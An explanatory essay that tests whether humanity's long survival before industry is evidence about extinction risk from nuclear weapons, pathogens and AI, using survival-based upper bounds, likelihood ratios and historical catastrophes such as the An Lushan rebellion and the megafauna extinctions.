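# Does the low risk of human self-destruction before industry tell us about the risk from advanced technologies?

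## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and lived without industry for all but the last two or three centuries. Before industry, they learned to farm, smelt metal, cross oceans and make gunpowder. They also fought wars and changed the land they lived on. None of this ended the species. Some writers argue that because so many earlier inventions did not destroy humanity, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) probably will not either. Others think this record is almost worthless as evidence about those technologies, because earlier tools such as spears and ploughs could not have destroyed humanity.

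### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Before industry, the risk that people would destroy humanity was low.
2. Technology advanced many times without making that risk high.
3. Advanced technologies are relevantly like the earlier ones.
4. So the risk from advanced technologies is probably low.

The economist Bryan Caplan stated the argument clearly in March 2016 on the economics site Econlib. He lists five forces that have done a great deal of good so far: industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. A pessimist can imagine each of them ending in disaster, so Caplan wants to estimate how probable that is. He starts from how rarely disasters happen, then asks how long the good run has lasted, and finally asks how long people have been predicting doom on the subject. A very old fear suggests that the subject makes people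 paranoid, while a sudden new one deserves more attention. He starts from the rarity of disasters because he thinks that if fears came true more than very rarely, humanity would be back in the Stone Age or extinct, and that nobody should believe we have "gotten lucky a million times in a row".

Both sides accept the first premise, that the risk of human self-destruction was low before industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is one of the best-known writers to warn about advanced technology, and he accepts it too. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) holds that, apart from a comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species, there were probably no significant risks of that size until the mid-twentieth century. A critic can therefore accept that the risk was low before industry and that centuries of invention left it low, and still reject the conclusion.

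The critic rejects the claim that advanced technologies are "relevantly like" earlier ones. Any two technologies are alike in some respects, but the respect that matters here is whatever kept the earlier risk low. People may be cautious with things that could kill them all, or societies may repair damage faster than they do it. The risk may also have been low because people had little destructive capacity, meaning the most harm that they could do with the means of their time. Caution and repair could still protect a society that has nuclear weapons, but its destructive capacity is no longer low.

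The opposing view is that for most of history people lacked the means to destroy humanity, so their survival tells us nothing about what happens once they have the means. Koenfucius, a commenter on Caplan's post, argued that people ten generations ago did not have the technology to wipe out humanity, so the first 999,995 of the million lucky escapes involved no luck. That leaves five trials out of a million. Both numbers are rhetorical, but the comment correctly identifies the disagreement, which is about whether survival before these technologies existed counts as evidence. Bostrom (2013) takes the same side in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he describes the new dangers as ones that humanity has no record of surviving.

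### A strong version and a modest one

People use a strong or a modest version of the argument. In the strong version, the record shows that new technologies are safe, so a warning about a particular technology doesn't need to be considered separately. In the modest version, the record provides only a starting estimate of the risk, which has to be adjusted for what the technology can do.

Caplan's post falls somewhere between. He makes the modest claim that the historical frequency of disaster is a first step, and his test of how old a fear is can raise the risk estimate as well as lower it. But none of his three steps involves looking at the technology itself. Someone who followed them exactly would treat a new kind of bomb and a new kind of loom the same way if people had been complaining about both for equally long.

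In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to work out what the strong version could mean. He examines a cruder, related argument that because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless, AI will turn out to be harmless too. He considers three readings. The first treats the coffee story as an existence proof that fears can be mistaken, which refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain of doom. The second treats it as a reminder of a general pattern. This reading needs the further premise that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander points to tobacco and leaded gasoline as dangers that people worried about too little. The third treats the story as one small piece of evidence among many, whose value depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who went looking for a failed prophecy was bound to find one, so the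 listener learns almost nothing from hearing it.

Only the last two readings could support an estimate, and both lead back to the modest version because they require a fair count of cases. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on doomsday prophets written from the perspective of those who worry about AI, takes roughly this position. It calls the poor record of doomsday predictions a "technically valid, yet weak" argument, meaning a rule of thumb for someone who knows nothing else and who still has a duty to examine the concrete evidence. That seems right, but it leaves open the harder questions of how low the starting estimate should be and how much evidence it should take to change it.

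### Natural and anthropogenic risk

Natural risk is the risk of a catastrophe from processes that would occur without people, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Anthropogenic risk is the risk of a catastrophe from human activity. *Anthropogenic existential risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, specifies that the activity may be intentional or accidental. The term therefore covers both a war fought with engineered viruses and a leak from a laboratory developing a vaccine.

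Some risks have both natural and human causes. A new disease can pass from an animal to a person without human design, but how far it spreads depends largely on how people live. A thousand years ago, it might have killed the people in one valley and died out. Bostrom observes in his 2002 paper that travel, the food trade and city life could now carry it to a large part of the world's population. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) discusses the same case and adds another, in which a minor asteroid strike is mistaken for a nuclear attack and sets off retaliation.

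They handle such mixtures by asking how much of the risk would remain without modern conditions. From the length of human survival, they calculate an upper bound on natural extinction risk, and their most cautious figure is about 1 in 14,000 a year. If a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger at least fourteenfold. Most of that risk is then anthropogenic, even if the germ arose naturally. The distinction matters for the argument because long survival is good evidence about the natural part of a mixed risk but may be poor evidence about the anthropogenic part.

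Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the probability that a reasonable person should assign on the evidence available at the time. He therefore calls the first detonation of an atomic bomb the first existential risk that people made, because some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that this could not have happened. In this sense, humanity can "survive" a risk even when the disaster was physically impossible. Surviving such a risk is not evidence of skill, and anyone who counts narrow escapes has to decide whether to include it.

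### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Caplan uses "true disaster" for both extinction and a return to the Stone Age, and other writers use even looser terms. Three outcomes need separate names because the historical evidence on each is different.

Extinction is the death of every human being. It has never happened, but if it had, nobody would be left to observe it. This makes extinction the outcome most subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them.

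An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2013 paper divides these catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A collapse with no recovery would be an example. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismal and irreparable. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

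The history of the past 200,000 years provides clearer evidence about extinction than about the other ways humanity might lose its future. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination can, by definition, happen only to a civilization that has reached technological maturity, and no society has come near it, so their absence does not count as a success. Stagnation is hard to judge because whether a standstill is permanent becomes clear only when it ends. A toolmaker 100,000 years ago, whose tools looked much like those of his distant ancestors, could not have known whether his species had already levelled off.

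A global catastrophe is an event that kills a stated share of the world's people, such as 1% or 10%, without ending humanity. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 6% of the people then alive, depending on the estimate, and the Black Death may have killed a tenth, so a person who says that catastrophe has never happened must mean something worse. Alexander makes a related complaint that many failed doomsday predictions never claimed everyone would die, and that many events did kill vast numbers of people.

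An outcome in one category can be much worse than an outcome in another even when the death tolls are close. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations from existing. The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence, because evidence that the risk of extinction is low doesn't show that the risk of a war that kills billions is low.

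### Three different records

A survival record is a period, or a number of trials, in which a given catastrophe did not happen. Discussions of this topic use three such records, often in the same paragraph.

The longest record is humanity's survival for about 200,000 years, or more than 300,000 if one counts a fossil from Morocco whose skull may be more primitive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this record only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over that time. It covers asteroids well, but nuclear weapons have existed for only a tiny fraction of it.

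Another use of history counts the inventions that people have made without ruin, so its unit is a new technology instead of a year. This is the record behind Caplan's million lucky escapes. It bears on how often an invention gives people the power to destroy themselves, which Bostrom has elsewhere pictured as drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is still inside. The critics' reply has less force against this use of history, because the plough, which could not have destroyed humanity, counts as one more invention that did not bring the means of destruction. But past inventions can stand in for future ones only if they are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they came makes no difference to their joint probability. If later inventions tend to be more powerful than earlier ones, the order matters a great deal.

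Only one of the three records covers a period when humanity had the means to destroy itself, and it is by far the shortest. It begins in 1945 at the earliest, which makes it about 80 years long, and a stricter count would start later, when the United States and the Soviet Union had built up large arsenals. The EA Forum entry argues from this difference in length. Survival puts an upper limit on both natural and anthropogenic risk, but humanity has faced natural risk throughout its history and anthropogenic risk for only about a century, so the limit on anthropogenic risk is much higher. This higher limit is consistent with a high risk but doesn't show that the risk is high.

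The argument runs into trouble when it uses the length of one record to support a conclusion that depends on a different record. Caplan says that centuries of success deserve heavy weight. David Condon, another commenter on the post, replied that nuclear technology and computers date from the twentieth century and industrialization from the eighteenth, so most of Caplan's own examples don't have centuries of history behind them.

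### Four terms for weighing a record

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. A car battery, for example, might have a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any given month during its first years, and a 1 in 10 chance in any given month of its sixth winter. Five years without a failure show that the hazard rate was low on average over those years, but an owner who expects the same of the sixth winter is assuming that the rate has not changed.

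Hazard rates also help clarify the word "low", because the same risk can seem low when stated per year and alarming when stated per century. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10% to 20%, largely on subjective judgment. Spread evenly over the century, that is a hazard rate of about 1 or 2 in 1,000 a year.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old with a new motorcycle and no accidents can compare him with other nineteen-year-olds, other motorcyclists or other people who have never had an accident, and each comparison gives a different price. Similarly, a synthetic virus is a new technology, a weapon and a pathogen, and the choice among those classes can determine the estimate before anyone examines the virus itself.

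The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. If 12 of the last 100 morning trains ran late, the base rate of lateness is 12%, and a traveller with no other information about tomorrow's train should start from that estimate. If she then hears that heavy snow is coming, she should raise her estimate, but the 12% can't be used to work out by how much. The modest version of the argument treats the historical frequency of self-destruction as this kind of starting estimate.

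The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a father wonders whether his daughter is a careful driver, with a 98% chance of going a year without a crash, or a reckless one, with an 80% chance. A year without a crash then has a likelihood ratio of 98 to 80, or about 1.2, in favour of her being careful, so he should become slightly more confident that she is. But if she had no access to a car that year, she was certain not to crash under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the year without a crash should not change his mind.

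Humanity's case is like the daughter's. One hypothesis is that people who have the means to destroy themselves will nearly always avoid doing so, and the other is that they will eventually fail to avoid it. If people before industry had no such means, their survival was equally probable under both hypotheses, so 200,000 years of it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If they could have come close to destroying themselves, through disease, fire or the ruin of the land that fed them, the ratio is above 1 and their survival is some evidence for the first hypothesis. How far above 1 depends on how much destruction they could have caused.

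## How much a long record of survival can prove

A long record of survival can be very strong evidence, but only about risks that people actually ran. Suppose a church has stood beside a river for 300 years and no flood has reached its door. If the chance of such a flood were 1 in 10 each year, 300 years without one would be almost impossible. If the chance were 1 in 100, the probability would be about 5%, and if it were 1 in 1,000, about 74%. The parish can therefore reject a rate of 1 in 10 and doubt a rate of 1 in 100 without knowing anything about rainfall.

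Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this reasoning to natural extinction. They infer the risk from how long humanity has survived, which accounts for hazards that nobody has discovered yet, because humanity had to survive those too. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and every other known hazard would leave out the undiscovered ones.

### From years of survival to an upper bound

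Assume that the hazard rate, written μ, is the same every year. Fossil studies give some support for this, since a constant risk of extinction describes the histories of many groups of species well. The chance of getting through one year is then e^(−μ), which for small rates is almost exactly 1 − μ. Lasting t years means getting through every one of them, so the yearly chances multiply:

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

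The product μt is the cumulative hazard over the period. The chance of surviving the period is 37% when μt is 1, 10% when it is 2.3, and one in a million when it is 13.8.

The upper bound this record gives depends on how improbable the record must be under a given rate before we reject that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have lasted 200,000 years. The relative likelihood of a rate is the probability of the record at that rate divided by its probability at the baseline, so a relative likelihood of 0.1 means the record is a tenth as probable as at the baseline. For 200,000 years, any rate above 2.3/200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year, has a relative likelihood below 0.1. If we reject only rates with a relative likelihood below one in a million, the bound rises to 13.8/200,000, which is the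 cautious figure of 1 in 14,000 a year.

The bound tightens in proportion to the length of the record, so it depends on when humanity began:

| Starting point | Years of survival | Bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| The Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
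| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

None of these figures is the probability that the true rate lies above the bound, which also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was a hundred times as probable as a negligible one should still think it ten times as probable after considering the 200,000 years of human survival. The one-in-a-million standard is for people who want a bound that would hold for almost any starting opinion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also model observation selection effects and find them unlikely to change the bounds much.

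The bottom row of the table needs more caution than the others. There, "humanity" means the whole genus, so the record counts as unbroken even though *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out. That is reasonable if the question is whether some kind of human will survive, but it overstates the record if the question is about one species.

### Other figures from the same record

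Other estimates of natural risk start from the same 200,000 years but reach quite different numbers, mainly because not all of them are upper bounds. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explained his reasoning in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). At a risk of 1% a century, humanity would have had only about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. He concludes that the risk is below about 1 in 2,000 a century. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, a post about Ord's book on existential risk, treats that number as a best guess and gives 0.34% a century as the upper bound that one can hold with extreme confidence. At 0.34% a century, humanity had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving until now. At 1 in 2,000 a century, it had a 37% chance, so its survival would not be surprising.

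Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a rule for estimating the probability of a failure that has never happened. The estimate for each period is 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, that gives about 2 in a million per year. This is roughly a fortieth of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious bound, but the two are compatible because Baum estimates the rate, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an upper limit on it.

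A simpler calculation appeared in a report for the British government's chief scientific adviser. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) used the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* and the 18,000 centuries of *Homo erectus*. They argued that such long survival would have been unlikely if the natural risk were above 1 in 500 a century on the shorter record, or 1 in 5,000 on the longer one. They calculated that either record would have had a probability below 2% at those rates. This is correct for the shorter record, since (1 − 1/500)^2,000 is 1.8%, but for the longer one (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 is about 2.7%. The error is small, since a rate of 1 in 4,600 a century would bring the longer record down to 2%. The 1 in 500 figure is also consistent with the later paper. It is about 1 in 50,000 a year, which is a looser limit than 1 in 87,000 because Beckstead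 and Ord rejected only rates that gave the record less than a 2% chance, while the later paper's milder standard rejects those that gave it less than 10%.

### Checks against other species and past disasters

If the bound is correct, similar species should not have died out much faster than it allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect several estimates of mammal extinction rates. The highest, a median from fossil data, is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for a single species. Even that is well below the 200,000-year bound.

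Evidence from extinct relatives of modern humans supports a similar conclusion. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. These medians imply a hazard rate of roughly 1 or 2 in a million a year. These comparisons probably overstate the danger of a catastrophe, since a species can also leave the fossil record by evolving gradually into another one. But they fit less well with the bound from the genus *Homo*, 1 in 870,000 a year. The highest mammal rate is above that bound, as one would expect if a genus can outlast the species in it.

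The other check is how often possible causes of extinction occur. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives only one in about 30 million years. One estimate for very large volcanic eruptions is much higher, at once in 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their most cautious bound, but that bound is 1 in 14,000, which is slightly higher. The rate is far above their bound of 1 in 87,000, but is compatible with it if most such eruptions leave survivors, as the evidence suggests. Human communities in South Africa continued to thrive after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

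Agreement with the fossil record of other mammals can't prove the bound, because humans differ from other species. It does make a large error unlikely, and those fossils would look the same whether or not humans had survived to study them.

### What the same years show about people before industry

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave anthropogenic risk out of their estimate, but the years of survival they count also put an upper bound on the risk that pre-industrial people posed to themselves. Those people had to survive their own wars, fires and tools as well as asteroids and eruptions. The total hazard is the sum of the natural and human parts, so neither part can exceed the upper bound on the total. By the one-in-ten standard, the chance that people would wipe out their own species averaged less than 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century. This supports the argument's first premise,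 that the risk was low before industry, without requiring a theory of why it was low.

These limits apply to the average rate over 200,000 years, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and only those years are relevant to how dangerous farmers, cities and armies were to the species. Over 10,000 years, the one-in-ten standard excludes rates above about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century. The one-in-a-million standard excludes only rates above about 1 in 720 a year, or 13% a century. Nearly everyone thinks ancient empires posed a far smaller risk than 13% a century, but that belief relies on what those empires were able to destroy, not just on the fact that humanity outlived them.

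### When a bound on the past applies to the present

Applying the bound to the present requires a further assumption, that the risk is no higher now than it was then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or declined. The bound still holds if the risk has declined, because an upper limit on the old rate is also an upper limit on any lower rate. Ord relaxes the condition a little in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020). He says the risk may go up and down as long as nobody can tell which way it has gone, a condition he calls "expectably constant". A long record is much less helpful when there is good reason to think the risk has been rising.

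Asteroids meet the condition easily. Their paths don't depend on human history, and people are harder to wipe out than they used to be. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that humans spent about 130,000 of their 200,000 years in Africa alone, so a disaster there might have reached everybody. They now live on many continents and grow a much wider variety of crops. Natural pandemics are harder to classify. Modern travel spreads disease faster, but medicine and quarantine counteract this, and Ord isn't sure how the two balance. He prefers not to class pandemics as natural risks, because the reassurance from long survival doesn't fully apply to them.

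Baum thinks the condition fails much more widely. He accepts that natural hazards have probably changed little, since it would be a strange coincidence if they had intensified just as civilization appeared. But the society they strike has changed. A solar storm that could wreck today's power grids would not have harmed people who had no grids. He thinks we can learn little from 200,000 years of human survival about how well modern civilization would withstand a natural disaster, and that the collapse of civilization may matter nearly as much as extinction.

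His objection is strong for collapse but weaker for extinction. Extinction would require killing people on every continent, including those who depend least on power grids and trade, so humanity's greater spread probably does lower that risk. But there is no long record of survival for a global civilization, because one has existed for only a few centuries at most. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a recent review of the field, cites the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year and immediately adds Baum's caution.

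Both sides of that dispute agree about entirely new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that they can offer "no similar guarantee" for risks that human ancestors did not face, such as anthropogenic climate change and nuclear or biological warfare. They think anthropogenic extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but add that judging this "relies far more on speculation".

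Humanity's long survival is a reason to lower our initial estimate of the risk from asteroids, but not of the risk from new technologies. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this doesn't make the risk from technology high, and the case for a high estimate has to come from elsewhere.

Ord also allows that the long record of survival may be some evidence about new dangers. People may have survived natural hazards because the hazards rarely struck, or because people coped when they did. If asteroids just missed, we can't infer anything from that about nuclear war. But humans also lived through ice ages and the rapid warming at the end of the last one, and whatever helped them adapt might help again. Ord thinks this should make people feel a little safer about risks that humans create. However, this argument rests on people's resilience to particular shocks, which we can't judge from the 200,000-year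 length of the record alone.

### A rise at the end of the record

Suppose an engineer built a dam upstream of the church ten years ago. The 300 dry years are still good evidence about the river, but the first 290 have no bearing on whether the dam will burst. The parish could underestimate today's danger by treating it as equal to the average over all 300 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' mathematics shows how the same error could arise with human survival. They note that the rate can vary. If it does, μ in the formula becomes the average rate over the whole period, and the bound applies to that average.

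If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 10 million a year for 200,000 years and then jumped to 1% a year for the last 80, the long quiet period would contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.02 and the short dangerous one 0.8. The total is 0.82, so the chance of surviving the whole history would be e^(−0.82), or 44%, and survival to the present would not be improbable.

Dividing 0.82 by the 200,080 years gives an average risk of about 4.1 in a million a year, or 1 in 244,000, which is well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. Yet the people alive at the end face a risk of 1% a year, about 2,400 times the average. At that rate, their chance of extinction over the next century is 63%. The published bound is correct for the average over the whole period, but it doesn't limit the risk in the years they live in, so it gives them no grounds for reassurance.

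If the rate had stayed at 1 in 10 million throughout, the chance of surviving until now would have been 98%, compared with 44% if it had risen to 1% for the last 80 years. The record therefore favours "no rise" over "a rise to 1%" by about 2.2 to 1. This ratio depends only on the last 80 years, because the two histories are identical until then, so adding another million years of survival at the beginning would not change it.

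The 1% rate is based on the work of Martin Hellman, who has applied engineering methods of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence and estimates that it currently has a chance of failing on the order of 1% a year. But his estimate in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* is for a major nuclear war, which many people might survive. The example uses the same number for extinction only to show how large a rise in risk could go undetected in the record.

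### The same test applied to the years since 1945

If the long record can't settle whether the risk rose in the nuclear age, we can apply the same formula to the 81 years of that age instead of the full 200,000. By the one-in-ten standard, survival since 1945 excludes annual extinction risks above 2.3/81, or about 2.8%, which is a 94% chance of extinction each century. By the one-in-a-million standard, it excludes only annual risks above about 16%.

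| Annual risk | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 82% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | less than 1 in a million | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | effectively zero | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | effectively zero | 44% |
| 2.8 in 100 | 94% | effectively zero | 10% |

A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year could not plausibly have lasted through human history, but surviving 81 years is only weak evidence against it. A later starting date loosens the bound further. If we count from 1955, when Hellman says the era of nuclear deterrence began, the one-in-ten standard excludes only rates above about 3.2% a year.

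Ord points out that humanity's short record with anthropogenic risk is compatible with a risk of 50% a century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 81 years is 0.5^0.81, or about 57%. Even if we count from the Industrial Revolution and allow three full centuries, the chance is 12.5%, which is still above the one-in-ten threshold.

Humanity's survival over the 81 years since 1945 is compatible with a risk of 50% a century, but also with a risk close to zero, so it is weak evidence for either. Ord himself puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. If that had been the rate since 1945, the chance of surviving until now would have been 99.9%, compared with 57% if the risk had been 50% a century. The years since 1945 therefore favour the lower figure by less than 2 to 1, although the two figures differ by a factor of 500.

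For the same reason, a high estimate from a short record should not by itself cause alarm. Baum's rule gives about 4 in 1,000 a year for the 77 nuclear years he counted, and 2 in a million for the 200,000 years of human existence. The first estimate is about two thousand times the second only because the record is shorter. The rule would give 4 in 1,000 for any technology, however harmless, that had existed for 77 years without ending the world.

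Waiting would improve the evidence only slowly. Excluding a risk of 1% a year by the one-in-ten standard takes about 230 years of survival, which for nuclear weapons means waiting until 2175. Excluding a risk of 0.1% a year takes 2,300 years. Hellman compares the years of nuclear deterrence to a run of coin tosses that have all landed tails. Because such a run is hard to interpret, he also looks at the tosses that nearly landed heads, meaning the times when deterrence nearly failed.

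## What people destroyed with pre-industrial means

Humanity's survival limits how high the risk of extinction could plausibly have been, but it doesn't show how close people came to extinction. A species that never lost more than a village and a species that repeatedly lost a tenth of its members would have the same survival record. To find out which describes people before industry, we have to look at the disasters they lived through and how much human actions caused or spread those disasters.

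### A count of large catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, then divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out genocides, because war death tolls often included them already, and technological disasters, because they killed far fewer people.

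He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and only three were natural disasters. The rest were 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics and 6 cases of forced labour. Seventeen of the events killed at least 1% of the world's people in less than a decade. Eleven of those happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year, or two a century.

He used a curve to estimate how often deadlier events happen. Among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the death toll, so a loss ten times as large happens about a tenth as often. That gives 0.2% a year for a loss of 10% of humanity, or once in five centuries.

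Neither figure is purely pre-industrial, since the years after 1500 include the twentieth century. Steinhardt found no clear change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, but with so few events, the statistical tests could have missed a real one.

Unreliable records are a bigger problem. The rate in Steinhardt's data seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He thinks this is very likely reporting bias. Only 6 of the 17 worst events happened before 1500, although that period is much longer, and some disasters probably left no usable record. Missing events make the estimated rate too low, while exaggerated death tolls make it too high. For example, Steinhardt mentions a 97% fall in human numbers after the Toba eruption, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes a near-extinction unlikely.

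Most of these events had both human and natural causes, so we can't divide the list neatly into natural and human-caused catastrophes. Bad harvests and bad government together caused famines. In nineteenth-century China, hunger contributed to the unrest that started the Taiping Rebellion, and many of the rebellion's victims then died of drought, famine and disease.

Extending Steinhardt's curve to a loss of 100% would give an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, we would expect about 40 extinctions in 200,000 years. The comparison is rough, because the curve describes recent centuries and small bands of hunters may have had fewer epidemics and wars of this kind. Still, it suggests that something prevented large catastrophes from killing everyone.

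### Three catastrophes with disputed death tolls

In December 755, the general An Lushan rebelled against China's Tang dynasty, and the war lasted more than seven years. The census recorded 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764. If all 36 million missing people had died, the war would have killed about a sixth of humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker used this figure to rank the rebellion as the worst atrocity in history relative to world population.

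The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* notes that historians generally consider a death toll of 36 million too high. The census was a tax register, and it shrank because people died, moved away or dropped out of the records. Several northern provinces, with about a quarter of the empire's people, were no longer under the control of the imperial tax office. That alone could account for some 13 million of the missing names. The historian Hans Bielenstein wrote in 1947 that only a "comically naive" reader would take the drop literally.

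An earlier collapse supports the sceptics. The registers listed 8.9 million households in 609 and 2.9 million about 30 years later, after rebellions had brought down the previous dynasty. By 755 they listed 8.9 million again, with more than four times as many people as at the low point. For births alone to explain this increase, the population would have had to grow by more than 1% a year for over a century, which is very fast for a pre-industrial society. Part of the recovery was probably officials registering survivors whom the earlier count had missed.

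In *Fact or Fiction*, Deng (2003) defends the Chinese censuses against such doubts, arguing that officials could count competently, had good reason to find every taxpayer, and checked registers of people against registers of households and land. He also accuses modern scholars of discarding figures simply because they fluctuate too much. His argument is persuasive for a working administration but much weaker for 764, when the government had just lost control of whole provinces.

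Matthew White, the source of Pinker's figure of 36 million, later lowered his estimate to 13 million, or about 6% of humanity on the same estimate of world population. Little more than 2 million deaths would put the rebellion above Steinhardt's 1% threshold, so it almost certainly belongs among the large catastrophes. Whether it killed 10% of humanity depends on how we interpret the census.

The thirteenth-century Mongol conquests raise the same difficulty over a larger area. High estimates reach about 40 million deaths, roughly a tenth of the world's people. Much of that total comes from China, which may have had around 120 million people before the conquest. The Mongol census of 1290 recorded about 59 million. War, famine and disease certainly killed many of the missing, but others had fled or become dependants of Mongol nobles, who did not always register them. Even Deng makes an exception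 for this period, because the Mongols appointed illiterate officials. In Persia, the chronicler Juvayni put the death toll in the city of Merv at 1.3 million, more people than modern historians think the city could have held.

The conquests took about seventy years, so they don't meet Steinhardt's requirement that the deaths occur within a decade. His figure of 2% a year therefore leaves out slow catastrophes, including some of the worst.

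The deaths in the Americas after 1492 were also spread over many decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population. Koch and colleagues start from a population of about 60 million in 1492 and estimate a loss of about 55 million by 1600, again around a tenth of humanity. Other estimates of the original population range from under 10 million to over 100 million, so the number of deaths is very uncertain.

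Historians also disagree about how much of the loss disease alone caused. Steinhardt holds that disease killed more people than war did. But colonists enslaved people, drove them from their land and destroyed their food supplies, and hungry, displaced people die more easily of infections. Nobody designed the germs or understood how they worked. Ordinary contact spread them, which makes the Americas the clearest pre-industrial case of people causing a global catastrophe without the knowledge to plan one.

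*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to treating such events as less serious because humanity survived. Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies the annihilation of a people as a "local terminal risk", which it ranks below an existential risk. The chapter calls this callous and cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapse that others fear.

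This is a fair objection to judging importance only by whether the species survives. It doesn't change the estimate of extinction risk, but it affects how we explain that risk. Pre-industrial people destroyed whole societies, sometimes deliberately. If the risk of extinction was still low, general restraint is a poor explanation.

### The loss of the large mammals

People with spears and fire could also help drive a species to extinction. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, mammoths, giant ground sloths, Australia's giant marsupials and many other large mammals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning et al., 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more at the start of that period, of which 11 survive. At the background rate Steinhardt uses, about one extinction per million years for each species, we would expect only two or three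 of the 57 to have died out.

The pattern suggests that humans were responsible. The losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, and much heavier in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived late. Large animals suffered far more than small ones. Svenning and colleagues add that earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods had not caused a comparable loss of large species, and conclude that humans were the main cause.

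But many of the losses in North America also coincided with abrupt climate shifts at the end of the last ice age, and archaeologists have found few sites there where people clearly killed the animals that vanished. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who attribute most extinctions in Australia and on islands to people, most of those in Eurasia to climate, and those in North America mainly to people, with climate adding to the losses. They consider a mass extinction of large, slow-breeding animals highly unlikely without humans, though some species might have lasted longer in a stable climate.

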